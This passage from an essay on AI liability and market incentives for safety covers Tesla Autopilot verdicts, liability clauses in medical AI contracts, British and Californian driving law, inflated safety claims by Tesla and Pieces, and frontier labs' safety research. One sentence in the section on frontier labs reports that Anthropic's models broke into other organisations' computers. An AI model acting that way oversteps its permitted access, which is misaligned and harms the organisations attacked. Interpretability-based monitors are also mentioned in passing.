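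In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, should approve each automated lane change with the turn signal. Elish cites this as an example of a human who is "at once superfluous and essential", because a small movement of the hand makes the lane change the driver's own decision. About two million cars in the United States had Autopilot by December 2023, when Tesla recalled it to strengthen its checks on drivers' attention.

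For years, responsibility stayed mostly with drivers. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California in 2019 and killed two people, prosecutors charged its driver with manslaughter. In 2023, two California juries rejected claims that Autopilot had caused crashes.

Tesla's first large defeat came in August 2025, in a case brought by the family of Naibel Benavides Leon and by Dillon Angulo. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to find a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside it. She died and he was badly injured.

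The jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $42.6 million, which implies that the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The developer's share of the cost, *f*, was one-third before the punitive damages and nearly 190% with them. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million and that dozens of similar cases are in the courts.

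The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million.

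Tesla's supporters have a reasonable case. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) points out that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups and insurers point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They expect manufacturers to leave out new safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for not adding others.

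The plaintiffs had named three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The brief objects that the braking would sometimes respond to things that weren't there, and a car behind might then hit the Tesla. This is a real drawback of the braking, but not a reason to leave out the camera or the block. American regulators told Tesla in 2022 that they had received 758 complaints of such "phantom braking", according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

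Galasso and Luo (2023), in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, explain that a safety technology can pay for itself either because customers pay more for the product or because the manufacturer loses less in lawsuits. They call a technology "defensive" if nearly all its value comes from avoiding lawsuits, as with child-resistant medicine containers, which many adults find annoying. A camera that annoys drivers with warnings is probably defensive too, so a manufacturer that pays for only a third of the harm has little reason to fit one, just as it had little reason to fit the better brakes in the earlier example.

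Tesla's experience is the clearest evidence against premise 3 in the three sectors. It sold a system that needed constant supervision to very many people, and the first large damages verdict against it came more than six years after the crash. The verdict may make the strategy less attractive, but the amount is still not final.

### Contracts in medicine and lending

In medicine, vendors can move liability to the hospital through the licence for the software. Three kinds of clause are common in software contracts:

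- A *disclaimer* states that the vendor does not promise accurate results.
- A *cap* limits what the vendor will pay, often to the fees from a set period.
- A *hold-harmless clause* stops the hospital from recovering its losses from the vendor. An *indemnity* goes further if it makes the hospital pay the vendor's losses when a patient sues.

Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and finds the hospital and the vendor equally at fault. Without a contract, each would pay $1 million. If a contract caps the vendor's liability at $100,000, the hospital pays $1.9 million. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it may have to pay the full $2 million.

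In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, Stanford researchers Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reported that they had searched more than 800 court cases about software and found only about 50 that involved relevant physical injuries, few of them connected with modern AI. With so little case law, the contract can matter a great deal. Mello and Guha advised hospitals to check AI licences for terms that shift liability, and to bargain for indemnities from developers and for information about how the model was tested. They thought hospitals could get better terms because many vendors were competing for their business. Their article does not show how many licences contain each clause, and nobody has a reliable figure because AI licences are mostly confidential.

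Older evidence comes from contracts for electronic medical records. Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in *JAMA* in 2009 that these contracts freed vendors from liability for errors even when clinicians had followed the instructions. The vendors reasoned that a trained clinician should notice a mistake before it reached the patient. Some contracts also barred hospitals from telling others about faults, a practice Congress restricted in 2016.

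These clauses do not bind the patient, who can still sue the vendor. But the patient then has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, which is hard when a doctor made the final decision.

A hospital that expects to pay for a program's mistakes has a reason to test it. The evidence that this incentive works is poor, because many of the hospitals in Pew's survey had not tested their programs. When liability moves to a customer who does not test the product, the vendor has less reason to test it, and no one else gains an equally strong reason.

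Lending works differently, because a bank cannot transfer its legal duties. American bank regulators said in joint 2023 guidance that using an outside company does not reduce a bank's responsibility to obey the law. A vendor may promise to cover the bank's losses, but if the model discriminates, the regulator can still pursue the bank, so the bank has a reason to demand tests from the vendor.

Vendors may also face liability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Courts have not yet settled how far that reasoning applies to credit.

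### British and Californian driving law

A legislature can also decide in advance who is responsible for an automated car. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, responsible for how each self-driving car drives. The Act requires these cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The regulator will be able to fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, and managers who hide safety information can go to prison.

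While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives. The immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and they don't do so in time. Parliament recognised the danger of blaming people for impossible handovers, so it required the car to give enough warning. The number of seconds that counts as enough will largely determine whether the law protects these people or makes them a new moral crumple zone.

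Under a 2018 law, a person injured by a self-driving car in Britain does not have to prove that the software was faulty. The car's insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the company. The government has aimed to have the 2024 Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how it works.

California relies more on permits. To get one, a manufacturer must show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages and certify to the California DMV that the car can detect and respond to situations on the road. The DMV can suspend the permit, as it did with Cruise. But state law mostly leaves compensation to the ordinary courts, where an injured person may have to prove negligence or a defect against a company that holds all the data.

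Traffic offences exposed another gap in September 2025, when police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026 officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice carries no fine of its own, but the DMV can use it as grounds for action against the company's permit. Both systems leave responsibility with the company when there is no driver, but the British one makes it much easier for victims to get compensation.

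Companies also lobby for laws that would protect them. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, describes a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driver-assistance systems. The bill stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### Developers that accepted liability

Some companies have instead offered to accept liability themselves. The best known is Mercedes-Benz, whose Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that lets drivers watch a film while it is on, won German approval in 2021. Quick reported in *Mercedes accepts legal liability for Level 3 Drive Pilot system* that the company would take full legal responsibility while the system was on, whether or not the driver was paying attention.

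Drive Pilot worked only at speeds up to 40 mph, in heavy traffic, in daylight, and on approved freeways. It cost $2,500 a year in the United States, according to Fortune (2024). Nelson and Niehaus (2022), two lawyers, called the commitment "practically illusory" for American consumers. A software update in June 2025 covered only 114 cars in the United States, according to Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025). This suggests that the promise covered far fewer cars than the two million with Autopilot, though 114 isn't a sales figure.

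Mercedes has since stopped making the offer on new cars. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* described the system in January 2026 as temporarily scrapped, and the following month WardsAuto reported that Mercedes was still working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. By November the company's technology chief was planning to go straight to Level 4, with mass production after 2030, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). The replacement handles city streets and motorways but is a Level 2 system, so the driver is responsible again. In *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, Bierenkoven expects it to reach selected Californian owners in December 2026 and the rest of the country in the spring.

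Mercedes gave limited usefulness as its reason, and there is no direct evidence that it feared lawsuits. But liability contributed to that limited usefulness. A company that pays for every crash has good reason to avoid high speeds and bad weather, and the restrictions that made Drive Pilot safe enough for Mercedes to accept liability also made it useful mainly in traffic jams. Few customers wanted it with those restrictions. A system that does more but leaves the driver liable seems to be easier to sell.

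In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD made a broader commitment, but only for automated parking. It promised to pay for losses the feature caused, for all owners in China whose cars had its "God's Eye" driver-assistance system. Owners could claim from BYD instead of their insurer, so an accident would not raise their premiums. Cars park at walking pace, and most mistakes damage only a bumper.

Digital Diagnostics accepted responsibility for something more serious, medical diagnosis. Its software examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and in 2018 it became the first system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. The company has committed to accepting liability for wrong results when clinics use the software as directed, and it carries malpractice insurance to cover that liability. The software is permitted only for adults with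 diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with this retinal damage. It checks for one disease and refers patients who test positive to an eye specialist. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it.

Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that the company must accept liability because the clinic cannot check the software's answer. A family doctor who isn't trained to read retinal images would be foolish to take responsibility for the software's reading of them. In 2019, the American Medical Association also called for developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis. It is hard to say whether the promise led to any extra safety work, since the FDA would have wanted the trial anyway.

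It is unclear from public information whether BYD and Digital Diagnostics still offer new customers the same terms. In all three offers, the developer chose a task where the possible harm was limited, and no human was supposed to be checking the machine. Robotaxi companies are in a similar position once they remove the driver. Premise 3 therefore seems to hold where the developer has removed the human fallback, but not where customers will buy a product that keeps one.

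### When the user could have prevented the harm

There is a respectable argument for shifting liability to users. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Sometimes that is the user. A hospital decides which patients to use a program on and whether to train its staff. McGee could have stopped the car before picking up his phone, which would have taken a minute. If manufacturers had to pay for all reckless driving, careful drivers would share the expense through higher car prices.

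Applying this test means asking what the user knew, how long they had, and whether they could act. Elish gives an example of a user who lacked the necessary knowledge. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technician could not have known, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level, yet they were blamed in early news reports.

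McGee knew he had to watch the road, and both he and Vasquez had time to look up and could have braked. A radiologist who reads the same scan as the program can usually disagree with it, although the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests that even experts are bad at judging when they should. A family doctor using the retinal software has no informed basis for disagreeing with it, and someone who is refused a loan can't do anything about a fault in the bank's model.

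Even when one person could have prevented an accident, the company may be better able to prevent accidents in general. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet of test cars needs human help 1,000 times a year and that its operators are paying attention 95% of the time. They will miss about 50 of those moments. The operator on duty could have prevented any one of these failures, but only the company can predict that there will be about 50. If it installs a camera that sounds an alarm and raises attention to 99%, the operators will miss about 10. Threatening them with prosecution is unlikely to do as much, because people do not choose when their minds wander.

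Watching a television show is a choice, so it is fair to hold Vasquez partly responsible. But the outcome was flawed because the criminal law addressed only her share of the fault. The Benavides jury had a better option. It could assign two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to the company that had made his inattention more dangerous than it needed to be.

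## Safety claims in advertising and what checks found

The Benavides jury heard evidence about Autopilot before it decided how far Tesla was to blame, but a car buyer usually has only the feature's name and the maker's claims to go on. If buyers can't tell a safe product from one that is merely advertised as safe, they will pay the same for both, and a firm whose sales have stalled may find it cheaper to advertise safety than to improve it.

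### When a safety claim is believable

A safety claim is believable if an unsafe firm would lose money by making it, or if an outsider can check it. A promise to pay for every crash is hard to fake because a firm with dangerous cars would have more crashes to pay for. Using the word "safe" in an advertisement costs every firm the same, so the word alone doesn't show which firms are safe.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two firms sell self-driving cars that look alike, but only one firm's cars are safe. Either firm would earn an extra $100 million if buyers believed its cars were safe. An advertising campaign costs $5 million, and both firms run one, so the ads don't show buyers which cars are safe. Publishing complete crash data costs $10 million in staff time. The safe firm would profit from publishing, because the data support its claim and would bring in the $100 million. The unsafe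 firm would spend $10 million showing that its cars are dangerous, and might lose another $50 million in sales and lawsuits, so only the safe firm publishes. Buyers can then trust that firm without reading the data, provided that someone competent does, and they have reason to suspect the firm that doesn't publish.

This works only if the data are complete. If the unsafe firm can choose which crashes to count and what to compare them with, it can make its record look good, spend the same $10 million and collect the same $100 million. Waymo publishes enough detail for outsiders to question its comparison with human drivers, while Tesla publishes much less.

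### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and added Full Self-Driving (FSD) in 2016 for a more ambitious system. Both need a driver who watches the road. In 2022, California's DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of using these names to suggest that the cars drive themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). The department also objected to a statement on Tesla's website that the company had designed the system for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

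In 2023 Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and implicitly approved them, and that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023)). It also said that nobody could buy either system without seeing repeated statements that the car was not autonomous.

Tesla did give those warnings, but they don't fully answer the complaint. The name attracts buyers who want to stop watching the road, and the warnings help Tesla blame them if they do. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla has often cited such disclaimers when sued over serious accidents.

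After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the administrative judge, Juliet Cox, found that Tesla had broken state law. She wrote that Tesla's choice of names followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted her findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot before it would suspend sales.

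Tesla complied and avoided both suspensions. According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had already renamed the other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Electrek reports that Tesla had discontinued Autopilot in the United States that January.

The order changed what Tesla could call its software but not the software itself. A more accurate name may reduce crashes if it leads drivers to pay more attention, but the new wording doesn't show whether it has. The case looks like a weak deterrent, because more than four years passed between the advertisements at issue and the decision, and Tesla then avoided the suspensions by changing its wording. The prospect of a similar outcome would not much discourage a firm from choosing marketing over engineering, which counts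 against premise 3.

In February 2026 Tesla sued to overturn the decision, which it called "factually wrong" and "legally flawed", and to regain the right to use the old names (Petrow-Cohen, 2026, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*). The suit appears to be undecided.

Tesla's customers have had less success than the DMV. Some Californian buyers are suing Tesla over its statement that every car it had sold since October 2016 contained the hardware for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court blocked them, for now, from suing as a class because they could not show that every buyer had seen the statement (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and Tesla denies the buyers' claims. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to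 Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

In April 2026 Musk acknowledged that millions of Teslas with equipment installed from early 2019 to early 2023 cannot drive without human supervision (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026)). He also outlined ways to compensate owners. But if the appeals court's ruling stands, a buyer dissatisfied with the offer may have to sue alone over a few thousand dollars, which is rarely worth a lawyer's time.

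In Europe, Tesla backed away from the "Full Self-Driving" name while seeking approval for the system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). A regulator that must approve a product before it goes on sale can put pressure on a company without winning a case, because the company loses sales every month they disagree. In California, Tesla kept selling cars while the case continued.

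### Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla also promoted FSD with safety statistics. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car using FSD was "10x safer" and that this would drive sales. Reuters asked 11 traffic safety researchers to review the method behind such claims, and 10 considered the resulting figures misleading marketing.

The largest problem was the definition of a crash. Tesla counted crashes of its cars only if they set off an airbag or a similar device. It compared them with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal data also record whether an airbag went off, so a like-for-like comparison was possible. When Marco Benedetti, a former statistician at the federal car safety regulator, made that comparison for Reuters, Tesla's advantage fell from about ten times to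 about three.

Tesla's figures also mixed different kinds of road. Cars crash less often per mile on highways, where Tesla's customers mostly use FSD. Suppose that every car has a major crash once in 1.5 million miles on highways and once in 500,000 miles elsewhere, which is close to Tesla's own estimates for the average American car. If people use a system for 80% highway driving, it will go about 1.07 million miles between crashes even if it is no safer than any other car. An ordinary driver who does 30% of their driving on highways will go 625,000 miles. The system looks 1.7 times as safe purely because of where people use it. (The percentages are invented.)

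In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from these figures and began to report highways separately, which partly answers the objection. But the federal data have no matching split, so Tesla estimated one from the crashes of its own manually driven cars, according to its safety page. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, complains that Tesla doesn't make clear which roads it counts as highways. The definition could make a large difference, since a state highway can have five or more times the death rate of an interstate.

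The revised claim was that cars using FSD have seven times fewer major collisions than the average American car. That average car is nearly 13 years old and lacks many recent safety features, whereas the average Tesla is about four years old. The highway figures that Koopman takes from Tesla show how much this matters:

| Highway driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Average American car | 1.5 million |
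| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 5 million |
| Tesla using FSD | 8.9 million |

A Tesla using FSD goes 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average car, but only 1.8 times as far as a modern Tesla that a person is driving. More than four-fifths of the difference in crash rates between FSD and the average car is also present when a person drives a modern Tesla without FSD.

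Even 1.8 may be too high. Drivers tend to turn such systems off when the road gets difficult, so the hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while federal crash reporting uses 30 seconds. The worst crashes can also destroy the equipment that would have reported them. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

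Tesla did not respond to Reuters, but it defends its comparisons on its safety page. It considers the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most direct, and says that tow-away crashes match its definition of a crash better than the main federal alternative, in which about 72% of crashes caused only property damage. It admits that its estimate of the national average could be too high or too low. Tesla is right that its own cars make a better baseline, but its executives promoted the tenfold and sevenfold figures, which rely on the national average.

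Outsiders don't have the data to settle whether Tesla's safety claims are true. In a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds details of crashes involving its driving systems from the public federal record. They also said the regulator doesn't make carmakers report how many miles their systems drive, a figure needed to calculate a crash rate. When Reuters asked the regulator about Tesla's claims, it referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment and has never taken enforcement action against Tesla.

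Tesla has supplied more detail in its effort to win European approval. *Article 39*, Tesla's online summary of that evidence, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. It also reports more than 230,000 tests of particular road situations in six European cities. The evidence is still Tesla's own, but the baseline is much closer to a fair one.

Publicity may also have led to some real safety work. Four former Tesla employees told Reuters that managers often started a project after a news report or social media video showed FSD making a mistake, such as failing to stop at a railway crossing. Five described frequent speeding, which they said engineers and managers treated as a low priority. If these accounts are right, publicity led Tesla to work on the failures that embarrassed it, which is a problem for premise 4.

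### An error rate for hospital summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (0.001%) and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*.

Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that a hallucination here meant an output that is "incorrect or misleading". A hospital would also need to know which errors count as severe, who decides, and what the 100,000 refers to. If each summary contained 50 facts, one severe error per 100,000 facts would mean one per 2,000 summaries, which is 50 times the rate of one per 100,000 summaries.

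A customer could hardly have checked the claim by reading summaries. Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for cars. Pieces was better placed to test the claim because it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

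In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation concluded that the company's accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major hospitals in the state were using the product. Pieces agreed to describe its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. The agreement lasts five years, according to Luminos' *A Landmark Case in Texas on GenAI Accuracy* (2025), and required no payment from Pieces, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*.

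Pieces admitted no fault. It said in a statement, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, that the attorney general's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court examined the figures, and the dispute did not establish how often the summaries contained a serious error. The disclosure terms could still help hospitals if they provide a definition that hospitals can apply to their own records.

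### Upstart's claims to investors

Investors have also challenged claims about how well a lending model works. In May 2022 a shareholder suit accused Upstart of failing to disclose that its model could not properly account for economic changes such as rising interest rates (Bloomberg Law's *AI Lending Platform Upstart Hit With Investor Suit on Stock Drop* (2022)). Upstart declined to comment. The suit concerned the model's stability, while Upstart's monitor was examining its fairness.

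The plaintiffs dropped that suit in July 2022, but a related one continued in Ohio. On 29 September 2023 the court granted part of the defendants' motion to dismiss it, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. Judges ruling on such a motion generally assume the allegations are true and ask whether the alleged conduct would violate the law, so the court did not decide whether Upstart's claims about its model were true.

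The court dismissed every claim against Third Point, an early investor in Upstart. It held that Third Point had not made the disputed statements, even though it had appointed a director who signed off on Upstart's filings, according to *A Win for Investment Funds and Sponsors* (2023) by Willkie, Third Point's law firm. An investor in that position has less legal reason to check what a company says about its AI.

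Another shareholder sued Upstart in April 2026 over the unproven allegation that it had misrepresented its model's accuracy (Law360's *Dunn v. Upstart Holdings, Inc. et al* (2026)). The suit followed disappointing results from an updated version of the model, according to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026).

### How common misleading claims are

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often AI companies mislead their customers, because officials have limited staff and tend to pursue the worst or most conspicuous claims. If three companies out of 100 face a case, officials may have caught every company that made misleading claims, or only three of 60.

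Lawsuit counts are a poor measure of how common false safety claims are. Alston & Bird (2025) counted 34 AI-related securities class actions filed from the start of 2023 to mid-2025, and found from nine early rulings that these suits were no more likely than other securities class actions to survive a motion to dismiss. Shareholders usually sue after a share price has fallen, so the number of suits depends partly on the stock market. A false claim that raises sales and harms only patients or pedestrians may never give shareholders a reason to sue.

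To measure how common such claims are, someone would have to check a random sample of them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues came closer to this in their review of European radiology products, because they started from a list of products rather than from complaints. But they looked for published evidence, and a vendor without any may still be telling the truth.

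## What frontier labs have done under similar pressure

More than a billion people use AI, so frontier labs are not stalled the way Uber was after the Tempe crash, when all its test cars were off the road. This counts against premise 2, because if nothing is delaying a lab's sales, the lost profit *D* is close to zero and there is no delay for safety work to end.

### Growth despite unreliable models

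Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to Mowshowitz, who considered this poor growth by the company's standards. At that rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. In the same quarter, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computers. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mainly to Anthropic's models comparing badly with competitors'. If Anthropic lost any customers over the break-ins, the loss was too small to stand out in the revenue figures.

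Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The concern is reasonable, because models still fail at things most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions of this kind, written in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants.

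Simple arithmetic predicts a gap of about this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of being right four times in a row. It has a 54% chance of getting through a 20-step job, although an agent that checks its own work may do better. The questions make the models look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one model had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

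Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents on customer service tasks in which the agents could issue refunds and change bookings. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Severe violations were rare, but the researchers think even rare ones could keep companies from using agents in high-stakes work.

They also explain how AI could spread so widely despite its errors. A programmer who uses a coding assistant reviews the code before it takes effect, so most mistakes waste only a little time. An unattended agent's work takes effect without that review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but few companies could let it serve customers unsupervised. Hospitals made a similar choice when they kept their radiologists and bought programs to assist them.

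Surveys fit this explanation. In McKinsey's global survey from mid-2025, 88% of respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function, but only 23% were expanding their use of AI agents anywhere in the company. Some of that gap was ordinary delay, because agents were new then. Nearly a third of respondents reported bad consequences from inaccurate output. In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was still urging companies to treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might err or be compromised. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model during any task.

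The labs are therefore growing fast while customers hold back from letting agents work unattended. Unattended work could be worth a great deal, so *D* may be large after all. But these customers want agents that finish routine tasks without mistakes, and a lab can provide those without addressing rarer and more serious dangers.

### What the labs publish on safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted generative AI papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Safety and reliability papers made up a larger share of the companies' research (383 of 2,157 papers, or 18%) than of the universities' (795 of 6,104, or 13%).

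The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for topics where deployed AI could do serious harm. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of them, compared with 6% of the universities'. For this comparison, the researchers divided the credit for joint papers among the institutions involved, which reduced the companies' total to 1,527. The last column below follows from their counts:

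| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 46% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 32% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 13% |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |

Companies wrote nearly half of the papers on accuracy but only about one in eight of those on misinformation. We would expect this pattern if customers' complaints were steering the research, since a business customer notices when a model invents a fact but loses nothing when a stranger uses the model to spread lies. However, the counts are small, and universities' medical schools probably explain much of the gap in medicine. Some of the accuracy papers also may not reflect separate safety work, because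 the safetywashing study found that accuracy scores tend to rise with general capability.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the gaps. A company that studies whether its chatbot is addictive may produce evidence for people who want to sue it. They also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which leads labs to study the model itself and neglect how people use it. People who fear that an advanced model will escape human control would reply that labs should focus on alignment research, and much of the companies' safety research is on alignment and testing. The 4% figure shows neglect of present harms to the public, but is much weaker evidence about whether the labs are preparing for a catastrophe.

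A count of papers also leaves out work that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers about moderation and filtering, though both are standard parts of commercial chatbots. Google DeepMind published noticeably fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to protect its commercial position. And the count ends before most companies had begun to use agents.

The behaviour of newer models gives some indirect evidence of unpublished work. The newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested broke fewer rules than older ones and were noticeably better at judging their own chances of success, which suggests that developers had trained them for both. Consistency hardly improved, even though businesses need it before they can leave an agent unattended. Either the labs have not tried very hard to improve it or they do not know how.

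In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the activity inside a model produces its answers, would move away from seeking a complete explanation and towards safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were making good progress. Some of the monitors on Anthropic's working systems are already based on these tools, although the team does not think the tools are reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

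Monitors that catch bad behaviour are safety work whether or not a customer asked for them. Lindsey's reasons for the change concern what the research can achieve, so it is weak evidence that the market pays for safety. The shorter horizon could matter for premise 4, because a team that wants results within 18 months will tend to work on problems it can already observe. That is risky unless the worst failures resemble today's.

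### Safety budgets and broken promises

Spending would be a better measure of safety work than papers, and Anthropic has money to spend. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion, and has committed about $800 billion to computing. One percent of its third-quarter revenue would be $168 million. These figures don't show how much it spends on safety.

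A large safety budget at Anthropic would not prove that customer demand caused the spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. Anthropic's managers can therefore justify safety spending that no customer would pay for, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish it from safety spending that customers do pay for.

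Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company is prepared to let outside evaluators work inside it, but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI faster.

The government nevertheless designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A very large customer thus punished a lab for a safeguard, much as Upstart's investors resisted a fairer credit model.

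OpenAI made the most specific promise about resources. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date". This would have been a substantial commitment, because compute (computing power) limits how many experiments AI researchers can run.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

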